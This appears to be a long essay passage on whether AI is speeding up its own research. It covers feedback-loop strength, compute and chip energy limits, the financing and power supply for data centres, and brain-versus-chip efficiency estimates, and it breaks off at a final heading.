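If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must speed up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) gives the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from algorithms and from training compute. If each used to supply half and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
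2. Algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour must grow by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after some months the same pace needs more labour still. Her rough estimate for October is tenfold.

Cotra points out that Anthropic staff gave a similar figure. In informal polls, users of the best internal model put their own gain at about twelvefold, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because individual speedups don't translate directly into a faster company. Cotra's figure also depends on giving labour half the weight. If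 labour had a third of the weight, the second step would require cubing instead of squaring, and the range would be 8 to 27 before allowing for lost easy gains.

The polls provide weak evidence about x. Doubling research effort between two models would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if the newer model scored less than 4.5 ECI points higher. If labour has a third of the weight, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points.

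Cotra's third step is the most useful part of the argument. A company whose human staff grows at the old rate can sustain a faster pace only if AI's contribution keeps growing. If the doubled pace has lasted a year, AI's contribution has probably been growing from model to model, as the feedback argument requires.

### A doubled pace from a loop that cannot sustain itself

A loop of strength 0.56 can double the pace of progress, so METR's finding need not contradict the calculation that produced that figure. Anthropic's staff and hardware grew during the year. Suppose that growth alone would improve effective compute by 1 per cent in some short period, and the loop has a strength of one half. The better AI then brings a further 0.5 per cent, that gain brings another 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. In general, a loop with a constant strength s below 1 eventually multiplies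 the pace by 1/(1 − s).

| Lasting change in pace | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 |
| 2 times | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 0.67 |

METR's whole range is therefore compatible with a loop well below 1. With a loop that weak, progress would slow down if staff and computing stopped growing. But the table applies only once the pace has settled. A loop that had just passed 1 would also double the pace at some point, so a single measurement of about two can't rule it out.

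*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Like the reproduction number of an epidemic, it has a threshold at 1, above which each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. According to the paper, AI development can pass this threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and can also be very fast without passing it.

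### A higher level or a higher rate

Ramez Naam interprets the evidence of 2026 as a rise in the level of AI capability, not in its growth rate. This could happen if AI tools quadrupled research effort once and then stopped improving as research aids. With r at 1, efficiency would grow faster until it was four times what it would otherwise have been, or about 15 months ahead of the old trend. It would then grow at the old rate and stay 15 months ahead.

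Such a surge would eventually add about nine points on the ECI. A doubled pace adds roughly 14 extra points in a year, so if Anthropic's index has a similar scale, a one-off gain could account for well over half of what METR saw. This holds only if the fourfold self-report is accurate. If labour has a third of the weight, the surge adds only three points.

Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models fit a single jump, at Mythos, with the same rate before and after. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they kept up the faster pace afterwards. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But METR's team knew of three recent ones, whose training finished between July and October, and three points at the end of a line are weak evidence for distinguishing a new slope from a jump followed by a slow return to the old slope. The lower estimate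 for all developers together is also consistent with Naam's reading.

The METR result surprised informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Mowshowitz says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their surprise is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that the loop will stay weak, though they were judging how much AI would help, not whether the help would compound.

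Further measurements should distinguish between these possibilities. If AI has only given a one-time boost, the scores of Anthropic's new models will return to rising at their old rate during 2027. If the feedback loop has a strength of about one half, the doubled pace will continue for as long as the company's computing and staff keep growing as they have. Only a loop with a strength above 1 would keep raising the pace after that growth stopped, and this is untested because no laboratory's growth has stopped yet.

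## Whether the supply of computing can keep growing

The strength of the feedback loop in AI research, r, was probably below 1 in 2026, so progress can keep its pace only while staff and computing keep growing. In Jones's equation with r at 0.7, algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles every three months if computing keeps doubling every seven. If AI companies' electricity supply stopped growing, they could add computing only by replacing old chips with better ones. Chips have recently become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, and at that rate algorithmic efficiency would double about every 11 months.

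A data centre's speed equals the power it draws multiplied by the operations its chips perform per joule. Physics limits the operations per joule, while money, construction and politics limit the power.

### Where a chip's energy goes

A processor represents numbers as electric charge on tiny switches called transistors and on the wires between them. When a bit changes, the chip charges or discharges some of these transistors and wires, and nearly all the energy used turns into heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical values for this energy in CMOS, the technology behind almost all digital chips. The table lists them in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules).

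| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One operation on 16-bit numbers | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

On these figures, fetching a single 16-bit number from main memory takes as much energy as about 530 operations. A program therefore runs efficiently only if it uses each number many times before fetching the next. The imbalance has grown as transistors have shrunk, because a smaller transistor needs less energy to switch, but the energy to charge a centimetre of wire hardly depends on the wire's width. Ho and colleagues found that the energy per centimetre had not fallen meaningfully between 2007 and 2022, and the industry's roadmap projects no fall over the following 15 years. Engineers can't simply space the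 wires further apart, because signals take time to travel. Nvidia's H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and in one cycle even light covers only 16 centimetres.

Using numbers with fewer bits saves energy on both arithmetic and moving data. The energy a multiplication takes rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 cuts energy use by up to 16-fold for arithmetic and fourfold for moving data. Going from 4 bits to 2 would cut the energy for arithmetic by at most another fourfold, and no format can be shorter than one bit.

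All this energy has to leave the chip as heat. The H100 gives off up to 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon. If designers pack in more transistors without cutting the energy each one uses, they must improve the cooling, slow the chip down or leave parts of it idle.

Idle transistors also leak current. If the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as older designs, they would waste about 520 watts when idle. In the early 2000s, the industry forecast that leakage would overtake every other use of power by the end of the decade. But manufacturers adopted fin-shaped transistors, which leak so little that 80 billion of them would waste about a hundredth of a watt. Forecasts that chips will soon stop improving have been wrong before, though no redesign avoids every limit.

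### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A single gas molecule in a box can represent a bit, where the left half means 0 and the right half means 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule in the left half without knowing where it started. A piston can do this by moving in from the right until it has reduced the box's volume from V₀ to V₀/2.

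One molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The piston's work is the sum of this pressure over the volume it sweeps out:

∫ (kT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀ = kT ln 2

If the temperature stays constant, the molecule has no more energy afterwards than before, so all the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this heat is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The result doesn't depend on using a piston, because erasing a bit halves the number of states it could be in. This lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

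The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, which is 250 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Conventional chips cannot close most of this gap, partly because bits have to be reliable. Random thermal motion can knock a bit out of its state, with a probability of very roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding it there. This probability is one half at the Landauer limit, about 1 in 1,000 at ten times the limit, and about 1 in 10³⁰ at a hundred times. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch in each cycle, the chip would make some 10¹⁶ errors a second at ten times the limit and one every few thousand years at a hundred times.

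An operation also takes many switches, and the chip must charge the wires between them. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer could in principle avoid it by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. It would recover the energy from its circuits instead of turning it into heat. Ho and colleagues leave such machines out of their estimate because building them would require substantially redesigning the hardware.

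### How much room conventional chips have left

Their estimate adds the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire takes up per volt. They set a range for each quantity in the most efficient chip that engineers could plausibly build for 4-bit arithmetic.

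| Quantity | Range at the limit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit |
| Switches (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, a tenth of them active |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 0.2 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | Today's value is at the top of the range |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 today |
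| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

The energy the wires use is proportional to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would reduce that energy 49-fold. But the lower the voltage, the harder it is to tell a transistor that is on from one that is off. At the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, a transistor that is on carries only four times as much current as one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saved.

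Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a typical maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. In 16-bit arithmetic, this is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so a reasonable range is 40 to 1,000 times. This ideal chip would still use about 70,000 times the Landauer limit per 4-bit operation. With the input values at the middle of their ranges, its wires would use about as much energy as its transistors.

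If efficiency kept improving 40 per cent a year, a 207-fold gain would last about 16 years from the H100's launch in 2022, until the late 2030s. The wider range gives dates from about 2033 to 2043. These dates may be too late, because the calculation treats the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits as representative, while real programs also fetch numbers from main memory. The industry roadmap also points to slower progress, with the spacing of transistor gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, whereas the estimate allows for spacings as small as 2.5. However, the limit Ho and colleagues set applies only to the present kind of hardware. It excludes analogue and optical chips and chips that compute inside their memory, which might exceed it.

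For now, chips add more to the price of computing than electricity does. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years used about $3,000 of electricity. Even if chips were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper, and further reductions would need cheaper electricity or better efficiency.

### Dettmers: the easy gains are gone

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for compressing models into fewer bits, expects the limit much sooner. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, starts from the difficulty of moving data. Shrinking transistors reduces the resources that arithmetic needs, but a processor has to bring in numbers from further and further away to keep its arithmetic units busy. Caches, the small memories where processors keep recently used numbers, already show this effect. They are all built with the same technology, but the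 larger ones are slower because they are physically further from the core. He says a company could easily make a chip rated at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but no memory could keep it supplied with data.

He argues that the performance AI chips deliver per dollar "maxed out" around 2018. In his account, manufacturers have since added features that each work only once:

- 16-bit arithmetic, followed by 8-bit and 4-bit
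- circuits built specially for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks
- stacks of fast memory placed next to the processor
- hardware that moves blocks of data without occupying the arithmetic units

Dettmers's research on short number formats suggests that formats shorter than 4 bits will trade memory against speed instead of improving both. He expects better ways of connecting chips in racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

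Dettmers argues that linear progress of any kind takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each step up in AI capability needs ten times as much computing as the last. If computing also becomes ten times cheaper between steps, each step costs the same. If the price stops falling, a step that costs $1 billion is followed by one that costs $10 billion, then one that costs $100 billion. Dettmers thinks the price has already stopped falling, and wrote in December 2025 that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained.

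Epoch AI's figures on chip prices do not support a peak in 2018. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, or about 40 per cent a year. Some of that came from the features on Dettmers's list, but raw operations per second, without them, still rose about 20 per cent a year. Dettmers fairly describes those features as one-off, especially number formats. Yet a long series of one-off improvements can look like a steady trend, and the industry kept Moore's law going by replacing one technology with another. To show that the series has ended, he would need to show that no further improvements will follow, and for chips as a whole he mostly asserts this.

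His account of costs also differs from the record. Spending on AI chips had been growing 2.7-fold a year, but he supposes that AI companies used to get steady progress for roughly steady spending. If chips stopped improving, companies would have to increase spending 3.8-fold a year to keep computing growing as fast as it did from 2023 to 2025. If they can spend at most ten times as much as they do now, that growth would last about 2.3 years with improving chips and 1.7 years without. The deadline of one or two years is therefore quite plausible, but it depends more on how much money companies can raise than on whether chips improve.

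### Fu: most of the computing goes to waste

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud-computing company Together AI, published a reply a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the constraints are real but thinks developers are far from reaching them. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' rated speed for useful arithmetic. The share is often below 10 per cent when finished models answer users. Fu also argues that today's models don't yet reflect the newest hardware, because developers trained them on older chips. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had barely begun to have an effect when he wrote.

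Meta's figures for Llama 4 Behemoth are consistent with his 20 per cent. The company reported 390 × 10¹² useful operations per second from each of its 32,000 chips. The forum writer Nesov notes that Meta used 8-bit arithmetic, for which the H100 is rated at twice its 16-bit speed, and also arrives at 20 per cent. The same speed would be 39 per cent of the 16-bit rating. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubled the chip's rated speed, and the percentage looks low partly because the useful speed did not also double. Dettmers would expect this if the chips were waiting for data.

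Dettmers and Fu may therefore be describing the same fact in two ways. When they appeared together on the podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, Dettmers again stressed the separation of memory from processor, while Fu stressed the performance that better software could recover. How much idle capacity can be recovered depends on its cause. Careless scheduling can be fixed, but idle capacity is harder to avoid when a model answers a single user, because the chip reads each parameter from memory and performs only a couple of operations with it. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each parameter many times per read, which is why Dettmers says that efficient use of large models requires a large user base.

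Even perfect software would sustain growth only temporarily. Raising use of the hardware from 20 per cent to 100 per cent would multiply useful computing by five, which equals 16 months of growth at the recent worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year. Reaching 40 per cent would equal seven months. Serving models uses only a single-digit percentage of the hardware's capacity, so there is more to gain there, perhaps tenfold, or almost two years of growth. These are one-off gains of the kind Dettmers describes.

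### What happened in 2026

Fu's point about lagging models has held up well. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. According to The Next Web (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the scale as "100K+" and said that 400,000 more chips would follow. The Next Web also notes that Nvidia has a commercial interest in the story because it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's figures are nevertheless consistent with the growth in data centres that Epoch AI has measured.

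Dettmers suggested in late 2025 that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau. No plateau followed, and the best ECI score in November 2026 was above the trend since 2024. That counts against his expectation that progress was about to stall, but his deadline for scaling does not pass until the end of 2027. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips had slowed since 2023. The large clusters that were new in 2025 have now produced their models, so much of the lag Fu described is gone and further growth needs more clusters.

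### Four ways AI could add computing

Both men take the supply of hardware largely as given. AI might change that supply in ways that differ mainly in how long they take.

| Where AI helps | What improves | What causes the delay | What ends the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Useful work from existing chips | Experiments and training runs | The best possible programs for those chips |
| Chip design | Operations per joule and per dollar | Testing, manufacturing and replacing old chips | Perhaps a 200-fold gain for conventional chips |
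| Chip production | Chips made per year | New factories, machines and power plants | Energy, materials and land |
| The wider economy | Money for research and computing | Growth in sales and investment | The size of the economy |

Dettmers rejects the second channel because he thinks even a superintelligent system could not meaningfully improve AI chips, or speed up the development, manufacture and testing of fast memory. The history of chips suggests otherwise, with an estimated r of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, well above the central estimates for AI software. But the industry achieved those returns when it was much further from its physical limits, and a chip with 200-fold room for improvement can double its efficiency fewer than eight times. AI could also look for ways around the limit, such as reversible or optical chips, which may have far more room for improvement, but there is no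 record of returns for such research.

More hardware would also ease the shortage of experiments. In the formula Whitfill and Wu use, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in research labour only doubles research effort if the number of chips stays the same. If the laboratory then doubles its chips, effort doubles again. If it instead increases its chips tenfold, effort rises to about 20 times its original level. A second feedback loop through hardware therefore helps more when the bottleneck in the software-only loop is worse.

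### How weak loops can combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts several such loops into one economic model. Research in each sector can raise the productivity of research in the others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the combined feedback is stronger than the rate at which ideas get harder to find. This condition is broader than self-sustaining acceleration, which holds hardware fixed, because here the loop produces the hardware too.

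A hypothetical example with two sectors, AI software and chips, shows how the loops add up. Suppose that each time either one doubles in quality, its growth rate falls by 20 per cent because further improvements are harder to find. On its own, each sector would slow down, with every doubling taking 1.25 times as long as the last.

Suppose that each sector helps the other. Better software improves chip design, and more computing lets AI systems do more research on software. If each doubling in one sector raises the other's growth rate by 30 per cent, a doubling of both multiplies each growth rate by 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04. Growth then accelerates, although neither sector could accelerate alone. If each doubling raises the other sector's growth rate by only 20 per cent, the factor is 0.96 and growth still slows. An economic loop could make up the difference. If the extra income from a doubling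 of both sectors paid for enough research to raise each growth rate by another 5 per cent, the factor would be about 1.01.

| Feedback included | Change in growth rate when both sectors double |
|---|---|
| None between sectors | −20% |
| 20% help each way | −4% |
| 20% help each way, plus 5% from higher income | +1% |
| 30% help each way | +4% |

Progress in software and chips must each speed up research on the other. If each doubling of software sped up chip research by only 10 per cent, each doubling of chips would have to speed up software research by about 69 per cent to prevent a slowdown. If better software didn't speed up chip research at all, better chips could never speed up software research enough to prevent one. Growth that barely passes the threshold accelerates slowly. If each doubling in one field sped up research in the other by 30 per cent, and the first doubling took a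 year, the infinite series of doublings would take 26 years.

Davidson and colleagues get a much faster result from a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With AI software research fully automated and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The low level of automation in the other sectors is the most striking part, since the loop apparently doesn't need robots that can build a chip factory unaided.

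But the result assumes fully automated software research, which no laboratory had in 2026, and it probably depends heavily on the assumed rate at which software ideas get harder to find. Published estimates of r for AI software range from below 1 to well above it. The infinity should be read as a sign of acceleration, as with Solomonoff's loop, in which a growing research community makes its own computers cheaper. Physical limits on chips would stop efficiency from growing long before it became infinite.

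### Factories, power plants and permits

A chip factory takes years to plan, build and equip, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, according to Ord. Growth models of this kind usually leave out such delays and let better technology raise output at once. If better AI takes three years to turn into more chips, the feedback loop between AI and chips can run only twice in six years, however much each round adds. A slow hardware loop could still raise growth later, but most of an acceleration within six years would have to come from software, cheaper designs for existing factories and money already in the economy.

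Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. All the AI chips in the world needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, so Altman's factory would add about five times that each year. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that money need not be the obstacle. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had invested about 150 billion dollars in five years, and Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for the last three years of that investment. Time and risk are harder to overcome. A chipmaker that builds factories to meet a boom in demand may finish them just as orders fall, so it has reason to expand more slowly than its customers would like.

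Electricity is a larger problem. If computing grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, power has to grow about 2.4-fold. In five years, 10 gigawatts would become roughly 730, enough for nearly 150 cities the size of New York. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, and residents who object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills can delay or block a data centre. A company can often build elsewhere, so a single refusal seldom matters much, but delays add up when the whole industry needs to more than double its power each year. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and general economic growth among the possible limits on computing, and add that politics and regulation could slow the deployment of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met.

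At some point, then, power would have to grow more slowly. If it doubled every two years while efficiency kept rising 40 per cent a year, computing would still double every year. Growth would remain exponential, at little more than half the recent pace, until the power or the efficiency gains ran out.

### Who pays

In the model's economic loop, AI makes the economy richer, and some of the income pays for more research. In 2026, part of the money came instead from investments made in expectation of future earnings. The Next Web reports that Nvidia held $99 billion in shares of its own customers. When a chipmaker invests in a laboratory that buys its chips, computing grows before anyone has earned the money to pay for it, which works if the earnings arrive later.

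Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, explains how high share prices could be rational and fragile at the same time:

1. AI does work that people used to do, so a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital.
2. Owners of capital save more of their income than workers do, so total saving rises.
3. With more savings looking for investments, investors accept a lower return.
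4. Lower required returns support high share prices, which pay for rapid investment in AI.

This is another feedback loop from AI to the supply of computing, and it can work even before AI has made the economy much more productive. But it lasts only as long as investors expect other investors to keep believing in it. If they lost confidence, spending on chips could collapse without any change in technology.

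The economist Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, thinks the AI boom is about to end. He points to cash shortages at AI companies, a price war between them, strain on the private lenders that have financed data centres, and higher energy costs and interest rates following US tariffs and the Iran war. Even without these pressures, he expects the boom to end because AI will raise productivity less than investors hope. Lenders had not withdrawn by September, five months after his paper, when the data-centre company Crusoe was raising about $3 billion at a valuation near $30 billion. This shows that money was still available, but not that the boom will last, since even a fragile boom can look healthy until it ends.

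A crash would stop the growth of computing without destroying the chips already in use, which last about five years. Laboratories that survived would have to make progress on roughly fixed hardware, which would test whether their AI could keep improving itself without new chips.

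## The brain as evidence of room for improvement

If the supply of computing stopped growing, AI companies could progress only by getting more out of the chips and electricity they already had. Nobody knows how efficient an intelligent machine can be, but the human brain is one working example. It learns languages, proves theorems and designs computers on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a computer monitor.

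### Where the 20 watts comes from

Physiologists estimate the brain's power from its oxygen use, because the body burns its fuel with oxygen. Raichle and Gusnard (2002), in *Appraising the brain's energy budget*, report that the brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight and 20 per cent of the body's oxygen consumption, and that the brain's consumption hardly changes with what the person is doing. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* puts a typical adult body's power at about 100 watts, a fifth of which is 20 watts. Starting instead from a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day gives 116 watts for the body and 23 for the brain.

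Other sources differ somewhat. BioNumbers' *Percent of total oxygen consumed by brain* puts the brain's share at 25 per cent, which would mean 25 to 29 watts. Medical Xpress (2023) gives 1,088 kilojoules a day, or about 12.6 watts. It also describes measurements on slices of rat brain, which used about a quarter of their energy to keep the cells alive and the rest to process information. The estimates differ by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what the brain does with the energy.

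### How many operations would match a brain

The standard estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a brain can, given the right software. He doesn't assume the brain itself performs anything like FLOP. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A good answer gives a number of bricks that would be enough, even though fewer might also work.

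He gives most weight to a calculation from the brain's own parts:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons (nerve cells), joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. Computing the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
4. Computing when each neuron fires takes between 100 and a million FLOP per second, which gives the same range for the whole brain.
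5. Learning, which changes the strength of synapses, probably fits within this range, and the brain's slower chemical signals probably add little.

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up. Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons or energy. But the retina does more than detect edges, and neural networks that predict its output in detail use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

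Carlsmith does a similar calculation for the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier needs 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the classifier needs 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If matching human vision takes 100 times as much, and the brain devotes between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its capacity to this task, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He calls these inputs "very made-up".

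| Method | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Neurons and synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, from edge and motion detection | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, full range | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Signals sent between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Most that an ideal conventional computer could do on 20 watts | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |

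The figure in the last row comes from the Landauer limit and depends on how many bits each operation erases. It would be a true upper limit only if the brain had to erase bits as conventional computers do, so Carlsmith treats it as suggestive.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of the task requiring more than 10²¹ is less than 10 per cent. Other writers give very different figures. IFLScience's *The human brain runs on 20 watts of power* quotes Advait Madhavan, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who puts the brain's speed at 10¹⁸ operations per second. The LessWrong forum post *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁸ and calls it "hilariously wide".

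To compare human learning with AI training, researchers multiply the brain's speed by the time a person spends learning. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a lifetime's learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

### A brain beside a current chip

Nvidia advertises a data centre in which 40,000 of its newest Rubin processors draw 100 megawatts. That is 2.5 kilowatts for each processor and its share of the supporting equipment, or as much power as 125 brains use. Each Rubin is rated at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which matches four brains on Carlsmith's central estimate. With its supporting equipment, the chip therefore uses about 31 times as much energy per operation as the brain. In 8-bit arithmetic, it does more than four times as many operations on the same power, so the ratio falls to about seven. Supporting equipment accounts for part of the power,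 but Nvidia says the previous model, Blackwell Ultra, draws up to 1,400 watts on its own, as much as 70 brains.

These ratings ignore memory, and Carlsmith stresses that operations per second are only one of the things a computer needs. If a program had to store one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would fill the main memory of about 350 Rubin processors, which would draw nearly 900 kilowatts. Those processors could perform the operations of about 1,400 brains. If they ran 1,400 copies of the same mind, each copy would use about 600 watts, but a single copy would leave almost all of their processing capacity idle.

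### Three kinds of efficiency

People who call the brain more efficient than AI may mean any of these:

- **Energy per operation** is the number of joules that the hardware uses for each arithmetic step. Only better hardware, or shorter number formats, can reduce it.
- **Operations per task** is the number of steps a trained system needs in order to do something, such as translating a page. Better software can reduce it on the same chips.
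- **Data per skill** is the amount of text, practice or other experience a system needs before it can do the task at all. Better learning methods can reduce it.

On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain has a moderate lead on the first measure. It may have no lead on the second. A language model that uses 100 billion of its parameters for each word it writes, with two operations per parameter, performs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per word. A person who speaks three words a second, and whose brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, uses more than a thousand times as many per word. Even if the model's chips ran at only a tenth of their rated efficiency, the model would use about 1.3 joules per word, compared with about 7 for the person. The comparison favors the model, because the brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body upright, and because a reasoning model may write thousands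 of words before it answers. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that trained models waste operations.

The brain's lead is clearest on the third measure. Carlsmith mentions that AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go during training. A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. In language, the difference is larger. For one of its performance projections, Nvidia assumes a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who heard a word every second, day and night, for 30 years would hear about a billion. People also learn from sight and touch, so a count of words leaves out much of their experience, but children certainly learn to talk from far fewer words than such a model is trained on.

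Training compute is the amount of data multiplied by the number of operations performed on each piece. The brain appears to learn from much less data than AI training uses, but to perform more operations on each piece.

### The argument from existence

The case for large gains runs as follows:

1. The brain is a physical system, so whatever it does is physically possible.
2. It reaches general intelligence on 20 watts, after a few decades of experience.
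3. AI systems use far more energy and data, and are still less capable in some ways.
4. Much more efficient AI is therefore possible.
5. An AI system that found the method would not have to stop at 20 watts, since data centres draw many megawatts.

*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* applies this reasoning to algorithms. If people get more intelligence from each unit of computing than AI systems do, better algorithms must exist.

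The argument matters for the feedback loop because of its fifth step. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. If its machines were as efficient as brains, it could run five million human-level researchers without new power plants. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the Rubin data centre already performs enough 16-bit operations for 160,000 of them. Chips as efficient as brains would raise that number 31-fold, but the software to run even one such researcher does not yet exist.

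The brain is an example of a system much more efficient than present AI, and one example is enough to refute the claim that no such system is possible. It is much weaker evidence of how large the gains would be, or how soon anyone could achieve them.

### Forethought's distance to the limits

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) turns the comparison into numbers. It measures the room for improvement in orders of magnitude of effective compute, and estimates about 12 for software. The estimate has two parts:

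- **Catching up with human learning: 5 orders.** Forethought assumes that a model it calls GPT-6 will exceed GPT-4 in training compute by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. That gives 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 100,000 times the 10²⁴ of a human lifetime.
- **Surpassing human learning: 4 to 10 orders.** A network with as many connections as the brain would benefit from far more experience than one life provides, and people spend only a small part of their lives on focused study. The brain's algorithms may also leave room for improvement. Evolution searched blindly, had to build with living tissue, and left people to coordinate through speech.

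The parts add up to between 9 and 15 orders, and Forethought takes the midpoint. It then makes similar estimates for hardware:

| Source of improvement | Basis | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training efficiency | about 12 |
| Chips of the present kind | A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency | about 2 |
| Any chips that erase bits | The Landauer limit, with 10 erasures per 8-bit operation | about 6 in total |
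| More chips, with energy from Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times the energy supply | about 5 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | A billion times more again | about 9 further |

Better software and chip technology would together allow 18 orders of magnitude of improvement. Adding more chips would raise the total to 23 on Earth, or 32 using all the energy the Sun emits. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note, and its estimates exclude human constraints such as regulation. Forethought also warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any of these limits.

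The estimate that chips have 6 orders of magnitude of room for improvement is optimistic. If each bit needed a hundred times the minimum energy to be reliable, only 4 would remain.

The estimate for surpassing the brain is the weakest part. It comes from Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them said they had interviewed people about possible gains, asked how large each might be, and had others review the results, and called the estimates "especially speculative". They are guesses by informed people about algorithms that nobody has seen. By contrast, the writer Jacob Cannell thinks evolution has already brought the brain close to the physical limits.

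### Five orders or fewer

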